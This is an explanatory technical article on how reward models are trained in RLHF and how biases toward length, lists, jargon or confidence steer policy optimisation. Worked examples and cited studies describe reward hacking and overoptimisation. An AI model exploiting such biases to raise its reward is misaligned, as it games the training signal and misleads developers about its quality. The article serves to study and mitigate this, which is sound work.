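# How biases in reward models steer preference-based policy optimisation

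## How a reward model is trained and used to optimise a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the responses that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Writing those examples is slow and expensive, and there is no single right answer to copy for qualities such as tone or creativity. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. RLHF therefore collects comparisons, fits a second network to them, and uses that network's scores to train the language model further.

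The second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the proxy reward. This number substitutes for the true reward, the actual quality of the response, which nobody can measure directly at the scale training needs. The language model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is "Canberra" while another spends three paragraphs describing Sydney and names it as the capital. A reward model might give the short, correct answer a score of 0.5 and the long, wrong one 1.5. A reward model has a reward bias if its scores systematically depend on a feature, such as length in this case, that does not make a response better. These scores are invented to illustrate each step of training.

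### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator chose the second response. The label records only this choice, not the reason for it, so such comparisons leave the reward underdetermined.

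To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. In the Australian example, then, the reward model predicts that 73% of annotators would pick the essay on Sydney. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

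loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. The update in the second case moves the two scores further toward the recorded order. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would leave it unchanged.

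The usual architecture, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the fine-tuned language model and puts a linear layer on top of its last transformer layer. The body of the network turns the prompt and response into a vector h(x, y), the embedding, and the linear layer, or reward head, reads the score from it:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

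The embedding has 4,096 entries if the reward model starts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, and 8,192 if it starts from the 70-billion one. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the constant b cancels, leaving w · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]. With the embeddings held fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between them. In practice, developers train the body and the head together, so the comparisons shape both the features in the embedding and the weight the head gives them.

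### From a score to a policy

The second half of RLHF adjusts the policy π so that its responses score higher. The standard objective is to maximise

E over prompts x of [ E over y from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

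This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. The strength β sets how steep that growth is. Suppose the reference policy answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and produces the Sydney essay the other 10%. With β = 1, the essay's share rises to 23%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. As β decreases, the policy moves further from the reference policy, until the score determines almost everything. The essay's share does not fall at any setting of β.

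Nobody can compute Z(x) over every possible response, so training approaches the solution by sampling. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient of the expected reward is a sum over responses:

∇J = E over x of Σ_y π(y|x) · A(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

The advantage A(x, y) is the reward of the response minus the average reward for the same prompt. Each response contributes a term that pushes its own probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. The term's weight depends on how often the policy produces the response and how far its reward is from the average. Subtracting the average doesn't change the exact sum, because the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. But it makes estimates from a limited number of samples much less noisy.

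Where does the average come from? Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF systems, estimates it with yet another network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), the reward model scores them all, and the group itself supplies the average:

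A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token of response i receives the same advantage A_i, and the KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which all the responses score nearly alike. They also object to GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and keeps A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G). They compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a reward that checked only whether the final answer was correct, and wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because no reward model was involved, responses that grow longer during training do not by themselves prove that a reward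 model favours length.

If a group of four responses to the question about Australia contains three "Canberra" answers and the essay, the mean score is 0.75. Dr. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of −0.25 and the essay +0.75, while GRPO gives them about −0.58 and +1.73. Both methods make the right answer less likely.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without training the policy. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If one response in ten is the essay, best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time and best-of-16 81% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance from the original policy as KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) for N = 1,000 and only about 10 for N = 60,000. Best-of-N therefore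 stays fairly close to the original policy, and it is convenient for experiments because the amount of optimisation is known in advance.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for π_opt for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the remaining log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without sampling during training. The policy then defines an implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. DPO makes the same assumptions about preferences as ordinary RLHF, but it gives developers no standalone score to inspect or correct before optimisation begins.

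### Reward hacking and the gold reward model

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. In the first formal treatment, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward counts each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning the attic alone earns half the true reward.

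This definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, every pair of reward functions is hackable apart from trivial cases. We could already have guessed that optimising a learned reward might go wrong, and knowing that the reward is hackable tells us little about whether a given training run did go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by the effect of optimisation. A proxy may track the true reward well under some base policy, but optimising it can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, similarly define hacking as a shift of probability toward outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective. These later definitions are closer to what people who train language models need to detect.

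Detecting overoptimisation requires some measure of true quality, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on real human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores played no part in the optimisation. A proxy score that keeps rising as the gold score starts to fall indicates overoptimisation.

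The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The design has an important weakness for studying bias, because it treats whatever the gold model rewards as quality. If the gold model overrates long answers and the proxy has learned to do the same from its labels, the experiment does not detect the error. Some researchers therefore measure quality with an outside benchmark. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) treat a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward score as a sign of reward hacking. A benchmark can also have blind spots, but it is less likely to share those of the reward model.

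### Where learned rewards remain in use

For tasks with checkable answers, developers have largely stopped using reward models of this kind. A program can instead compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against its tests. Baldo and colleagues describe such verifiable rewards as the standard in 2026. Developers can optimise against these rewards for much longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that verifiable rewards also remove the main reason for a KL penalty, since a rule-based checker does not become less accurate when the policy drifts from its starting point.

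No program can check whether a reply to a distressed patient was good, or whether a short story is worth reading. One alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still useful because they can capture qualities that are hard to put into words.

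Published training recipes show this division of labour. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which documents an NVIDIA model, describes a primary reinforcement learning stage with verifiable rewards, then RLHF at the end to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a model trained on preference pairs for tasks that cannot be verified. In its RLHF stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model that outputs a single score, and subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with length.

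Several of these recipes use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement of the responses, whereas the classic design computes a number from an embedding. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies this choice by citing evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses one to compare every pair of responses in a group, and still adjusts the resulting rewards for length. The group-relative advantage works with either kind of reward model because it is calculated from one number per response. The formula r = w · h + b describes only the classic kind, so a method that edits w or h has no direct counterpart for a model that writes its judgement as text.

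## What it means to change the direction of optimisation and not only its size

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates length can optimise less by strengthening the KL penalty, scaling down the rewards or stopping training earlier. They can also change which responses the reward model favours. Either remedy may shorten the responses, so a fall in length does not show whether the direction of optimisation has changed or only its size. The two remedies differ in how the policy changes if training continues.

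### Rescaling the reward

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β). If a developer multiplies every reward by a positive number c, the factor becomes

exp(c · r(x, y)/β) = exp(r(x, y)/(β/c))

Multiplying the reward by c at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c. For example, halving every reward at β = 1 gives the policy that the original rewards would give at β = 2. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to separate the size of a reward from its content. As β falls from infinity towards zero, the policy follows a single path from the reference policy towards the response with the highest proxy reward. Changing c only moves the policy to another point on this path.

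Adding the same constant b(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x has no effect on policy optimisation. It multiplies each response's weight by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are normalised into probabilities. The constant also cancels in the advantage, because it raises the average reward by as much as it raises each response's reward.

Two rewards have the same direction if one equals c · r(x, y) + b(x), where r is the other reward and c is positive and the same for every prompt. Damping is any correction that weakens optimisation without changing this direction. If c varies between prompts, the policy still follows the same path for each prompt, but it moves further along that path for some prompts than for others.

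GRPO complicates this slightly because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards. Halving the rewards halves s too, so the advantages stay the same and the rescaling has no effect. The KL penalty is a separate term, however, and GRPO does not divide it by s. At each step the algorithm in effect pursues

E[r]/s − β · KL = (1/s) · (E[r] − β · s · KL)

The KL coefficient, measured in the original units of reward, is β · s, so it falls when the scores in a group are close together and rises when they spread out. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same effect for the reward normalisation common in PPO. Even without normalisation, a change of scale may matter little in practice. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, and they expected rescaling to have almost no effect on those experiments because the Adam optimiser adjusts for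 the scale of the loss.

Some authors use "direction" to mean the direction of the parameter update. For example, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) projects gradients back onto a trusted low-dimensional learning trajectory. This constrains the optimiser, whereas the definition above concerns the reward.

### What the sign of an advantage decides

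The policy gradient is a sum with one term per sampled response. Take the term for response j alone, and write g_j for the gradient of log π(y_j|x) with respect to the policy's parameters. A step of size η moves the parameters by η · A_j · g_j. To first order, the response's log-probability then changes by

log π_new(y_j|x) − log π_old(y_j|x) ≈ η · A_j · ‖g_j‖²

The step size is positive and the squared norm cannot be negative, so the sign of A_j alone determines whether this term raises or lowers the response's probability. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) start from this expansion in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and build a method around advantages whose signs are easy to flip.

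The responses share parameters, so the other terms matter too. Response k adds η · A_k · (g_k · g_j) to the change, and a response with a small positive advantage can lose probability if the update pushes down a similar one. On the exact path of policies the combined effect is simple:

d log π(y|x) / d(1/β) = r(x, y) − E_π[r] = A(x, y)

As β falls, each response gains or loses probability at a rate determined by its advantage, which is its proxy reward minus the policy's current average. That average can only rise as β falls, so a response that starts below it keeps losing probability, while one that starts above it gains probability until the average exceeds the response's own reward.

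The sign of a response's advantage depends on the other responses as well as on its own score. Ono and colleagues point out that a large error on one response shifts the group mean and can flip the signs of the others. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related case, in which GRPO reinforces a wrong answer because the rest of the group is even worse. It replaces the group mean with a minimum score for correctness whenever the mean falls below that minimum. This flips signs without changing the ranking of the responses. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way on code did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained this way on mathematics did better on code.

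But a fixed baseline does not change the exact gradient, for the same reason that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not. The baseline's benefit presumably comes from how training behaves with small groups of samples. Flipped signs alone therefore do not prove that the direction of optimisation has changed.

### An example with four responses

Suppose there is one prompt with four possible responses, and the true reward is quality alone. The reward model also likes length and confidence:

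proxy reward = quality + 0.8 · length + 0.6 · confidence

| Response | Quality | Length | Confidence | Proxy reward | Advantage | Advantage with rewards halved | Advantage without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.05 | −0.025 | +0.55 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 | +0.55 | +0.275 | −0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.85 | −0.425 | −0.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | +0.35 | +0.175 | +0.15 |

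The reference policy gives each response a probability of 25%, so mean quality starts at 1. The average proxy reward is 2.05. A is the best response, but its advantage is −0.05 because its proxy reward is slightly below average. At β = 1, the optimal policy lowers A's probability to 21% and raises B's to 38%. Mean quality still rises to 1.12, because the worst response, C, becomes rare.

No choice of reward scale makes A more likely than it was at the start. Halving the rewards leaves A's advantage negative and reduces mean quality to 1.08. Optimising harder doesn't help much either, because mean quality peaks just below 1.13 when β is about 0.67, then falls back toward 1 as the policy converges on B.

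Removing the length term raises A's advantage to +0.55. Mean quality at β = 1 is now 1.22, higher than the original reward gives at any β. As β approaches zero, the policy converges on A, and mean quality approaches 2.

Mean confidence also rises, from 0.50 to 0.63. B, which has zero confidence, loses probability, and some of it goes to C, the most confident response and the worst one. A later section examines this problem in real training runs.

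An angle measures how far the proxy departs from the true reward. After subtracting each list's mean, quality becomes (1, 0, −1, 0) and the proxy reward becomes (−0.05, 0.55, −0.85, 0.35). The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is their dot product divided by their lengths:

0.80 / (1.41 × 1.07) = 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees

When every response has equal weight, this cosine is the correlation between the two rewards. Halving the proxy shortens its vector but leaves the angle at 58 degrees. Removing the length term raises the cosine to 0.80 / (1.41 × 0.77) = 0.74, which reduces the angle to about 43 degrees.

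### Three grades of correction

The mildest correction is rescaling by a common factor c. As in the halved example, this keeps the policy on its original path, and it is damping in the strict sense when c is below 1.

The next grade of change alters the gaps between responses' scores but not their order. A soft cap on high scores is one way to do this. Suppose a cap lowers B from 2.6 to 2.2 and D from 2.4 to 2.1 in the example. B still ranks first, followed by D, A and C. But the average falls to 1.875, so A's advantage becomes +0.125, and the angle to the true reward shrinks to about 44 degrees. Mean quality at β = 1 rises to 1.15.

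This very small edit to the scores changes the direction of optimisation, but it improves only the early part of the path. B still has the highest proxy reward, so mean quality on the new path peaks at about 1.21 and then falls back to 1, where the old path also ended.

Multiplying each response's gradient term by a non-negative weight is a change of the same grade. It can change the direction of the summed gradient even though it reverses no term's sign. If training ignores the terms for B and D in the original example, only the terms that push C and A down remain. If each response has a separate parameter, A's probability still rises at the first step, because the push on C frees much more probability than the push on A does, and some of it goes to A.

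The strongest kind of correction reorders responses. Removing the length term, for example, changes the order from B, D, A, C to A, D, C, B. Only this kind of correction can change which response the policy converges on as β approaches zero.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so its selections change only when a ranking is reversed. With four samples, it returns B 68% of the time under the original, halved and compressed rewards, with a mean quality of 1.05 in each case. Without the length term, it returns A 68% of the time, and mean quality rises to about 1.63. A developer can check a correction with little compute by scoring the same samples before and after. If the selected responses never change, the correction has probably only rescaled or reshaped the scores.

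Many real corrections both change the direction of optimisation and reduce its size. In the example, removing the length term turned the proxy vector and reduced its magnitude from 1.07 to 0.77. Lamparth and colleagues propose a variant that rescales the corrected reward to its size before the correction, so that any remaining change comes from the reward's content. In the example, this rescaling raises mean quality at β = 1 from 1.22 to 1.31.

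### The angle between the proxy and the true reward

The angle above comes from work on reinforcement learning in general. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as a policy optimises a proxy. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is a linear function of this measure. The possible measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

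For a single prompt, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities. With four responses, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one response at each corner. Karwowski and colleagues compare the two rewards only along directions in which a policy can move. Because probabilities must sum to one, in the example this means subtracting each reward's mean over the four responses, and the angle between the rewards is the same 58 degrees.

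The angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which is a stricter condition than ranking all responses in the same order. A correction can therefore change the direction of optimisation without reversing the order of any two responses. For example, under the original proxy, a policy that answers B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time scores 2.18 and beats one that always answers A. Under the compressed scores, the same policy scores 1.9 and loses.

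The true reward can rise and then fall because the optimiser has to change direction when it reaches the boundary of the polytope. Suppose the optimiser always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, it moves in a straight line, and the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches a face, where some probability has fallen to zero and cannot fall further. It then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

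The four responses follow this pattern. They start with equal probabilities, and C's probability reaches zero first, by which point mean quality has risen to 1.24. On the remaining face, B and D gain probability at A's expense, so mean quality falls back to 1. Without the length term, B's probability reaches zero first, at a mean quality of 1.44, and mean quality keeps rising along every later segment until only A is left.

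Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the reversal is in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, random decision problems and trees. They sampled pairs of rewards and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and later dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The experiments did not include language models, and the percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, though the geometric argument does not rely on that figure.

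The same geometry yields a rule for early stopping. Suppose the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, and the optimiser's next move makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case the move makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward, which falls once this sum exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the projected proxy vector

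The rule prevented the drop in all of their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In the four-response example, with the correct θ of 58 degrees, the rule stops at the first face, where mean quality peaks at 1.24. With the length term removed and θ at 43 degrees, it stops at a mean quality of 1.67, although continuing would be safe and would reach 2.

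Early stopping can thus find the best point on the optimisation path, but it cannot improve a bad path. It also needs an upper bound on θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, their guarantee no longer holds.

### Why the size of reward differences still matters

It would be wrong to conclude that only direction counts. On the exact path, the mean true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to

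std(proxy) × std(true reward) × cos(angle)

with all three quantities weighted by the current policy. The cosine captures direction, while the standard deviation of the proxy captures size. A reward model that barely separates the policy's likely responses gives it little reason to move, however well it ranks them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a result about training time. They define reward variance as the variance of the proxy reward over the responses that the policy produces for a prompt. Multiplying all the rewards by c multiplies this variance by c². They then prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, grows at least in proportion to

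(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

When the reward variance is low, the gradient is small. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the paper also reports experiments with ordinary sampled training.

In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained against several proxy reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, serving as the ground truth. Five of the proxies were trained on data with different shares of responses sampled from the initial policy. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the ground truth did but gave them scores that were closer together. All the reward models were put on the same scale, so a difference in units could not explain the differences in results.

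The perfectly accurate model had a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five ordinary proxies. The proxies were 59% to 66% accurate on the initial policy's own responses. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in ground-truth reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the ground-truth increase better, with a correlation of 0.94.

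One of the proxies did better than training on the ground truth in the first couple of epochs, but with longer training the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. In another experiment, with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. Its high variance made optimisation fast, but because it was inaccurate, the direction was poor and the ground-truth reward did not rise accordingly.

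These results matter when judging a correction after a short training run. A damped reward may look safer only because the policy has changed little so far, and a well-directed reward may look useless because the differences between its scores are too small. If the correction only rescales the reward, a developer can often undo the slowdown by raising the learning rate and adjusting β to match. Reward models that compress the gaps between likely responses are harder to repair, because no single scaling factor restores those gaps. By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its gaps.

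### Comparing runs at equal KL

These results suggest testing any proposed correction by comparing the true reward of the corrected and uncorrected runs at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. A correction that only damps optimisation cannot beat the uncorrected run in this test. The damped policy lies on the same path as the uncorrected one, and KL rises steadily along that path as β falls, so matching the KL gives the same policy and the same true reward.

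In the example, the policy without the length term has a KL of 0.075 nats at β = 1. The uncorrected policy reaches the same KL at a β of about 1.2. At this KL, the correction raises mean quality from 1.11 to 1.22 and mean confidence from 0.53 to 0.63, so the rise in confidence does not come from damping alone.

For small amounts of optimisation, a formula shows why the comparison isolates direction:

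gain in true reward ≈ std(true reward) × cos(angle) × √(2 · KL)

The approximate formula no longer contains the size of the proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy with a KL of K can gain more than σ√(2K). The formula gives this maximum when the angle is zero.

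Their second ceiling applies however large the KL budget is, and it grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. To test it, they trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, then either applied best-of-N or reweighted the samples to follow the exact path of policies. The peak gold reward rose with M about as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well. Changing the KL budget moves the policy along a given reward model's path, but raising the peak requires a different reward model, and training one on more comparisons raises the peak slowly.

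The KL penalty failed the test in experiments by Gao and colleagues, who varied it while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The penalised runs also reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, with no measurable gain in gold reward. Real runs evidently don't follow the ideal path exactly, so small differences at equal KL are weak evidence that a correction has changed the direction of optimisation.

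The comparison is fair only if both runs use the same optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while others barely increase KL but alter behaviour a great deal. When two methods differ in how much KL they use, a developer can still check whether the corrected run exceeds the highest gold reward that the uncorrected run reached at any KL. On a summarisation task, Ono and colleagues' sign-robust training finished above the highest gold reward that Dr. GRPO reached before collapsing.

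A correction can also change how quality varies with KL without eliminating reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports such a case for methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Adding a length correction changed the win rates attainable at a given KL, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened.

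## How biases enter a reward model's embeddings and reward head

A score r = w · h + b can favour length only if the embedding h represents length in some form and the reward head w gives weight to that part of the embedding. A spurious feature such as length can affect the score because the recorded choices favour it, because the loss gives some pairs more influence than others, or because the language model already favoured it before preference training.

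### What the recorded choices contain

Some annotators like a certain style. *compar:IA* (2026), which documents the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that style is hard to separate from genuine preference when prompts are open-ended. Users may also assume that a faster answer is more reliable, regardless of its content.

A feature can also correlate with quality without anyone preferring it for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model that could detect only list formatting would minimise its loss on those pairs by scoring the response with the list log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points higher. For a model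 that could detect only jargon, the best bonus would be 0.18 points.

The trained reward models went beyond these skews. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of human readers with those of reward models trained on Skywork. On average over five features, the exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Readers and reward models disagreed on only about 15% of pairs for lists, which people also like, but on more than half for jargon, even though jargon had the weaker skew in the training pairs. So the skew in the training data is a rough guide at best to the reward model's error.

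An annotator's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators who read distressing material for long periods with little support may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift. The shift biases the data when it changes which response the annotator marks as better.

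Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in a shifted state, and the shift raises the probability of choosing a certain response from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The probability in the whole dataset is then

p₀ + f · δ

Random errors cancel as labels accumulate, but the shift f · δ doesn't shrink, even if every annotator works independently. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores the favoured response log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 points higher.

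Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and their judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent observations falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal the shift, because they may all have shifted the same way.

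Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and present the idea as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has yet shown that such strain changes preference labels. Researchers could test whether annotators prefer validating responses more strongly as their exposure to distressing material grows, but they would need records that companies keep private. If labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and guidelines, that would count against the hypothesis.

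### Why more comparisons may not separate two features

Suppose the reward model can use only two features:

r = a · quality + b · length

Suppose also that in every training pair the better response is longer by an amount equal to the difference in quality. The predicted score gap is then (a + b) times that difference. A model that rewards only quality (a = 1, b = 0), one that rewards only length (a = 0, b = 1) and one that splits the weight evenly (a = b = 0.5) all have the same loss, however many pairs there are.

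The three models give different scores when quality and length no longer vary together. If a new response is one point worse than another but two points longer, the quality model scores it one point lower, the length model two points higher, and the even split half a point higher.

The same thing happens in an embedding with thousands of entries. When the embeddings are fixed, the loss depends on w only through the products w · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. If a direction v is perpendicular to all these differences, adding any multiple of v to w leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-feature example, v is (1, −1), which moves weight from length to quality.

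A reward is partially identifiable when different rewards fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy.

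If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the comparisons cover every possible behaviour, unlimited data determine the reward almost completely. For responses to a single prompt, only an added constant remains unknown, and it does not affect optimisation. Noise in people's choices helps because how often they prefer one response to another shows how far apart the two rewards are, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only which reward is higher.

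But real preference data cover a tiny share of the responses a language model can write, and in the example no pair contains a long, bad response. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is used in states very different from those in the data, its values depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. They also prove that a small change in how the environment responds to actions can leave the reward unconstrained wherever that change applies. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not directly apply to a single score for a finished response.

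Gradient descent does have such tendencies. In the example, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so if both start at zero, length supplies half of the score gap. Now suppose the comparisons stay the same but the embedding represents length on a scale three times as large. The weight on length then grows three times as fast and multiplies a difference three times as big, so length supplies nine-tenths of the score gap.

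The problem is worse if the reward model cannot detect what people care about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient. When the reward model had no information about the food, it put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and also relied on irrelevant variables. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A language reward model has a similar problem if its embedding does not encode whether a claim is true.

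Features rarely coincide perfectly in real data. In about a third of the Skywork pairs where only one response used a list, that response was rejected, and enough such pairs can separate formatting from quality. Pairs where both responses have the same style but only one is correct also help, because style can't explain the choice. But the two responses in these pairs tend to have very similar embeddings, and the standard loss gives such pairs weak updates.

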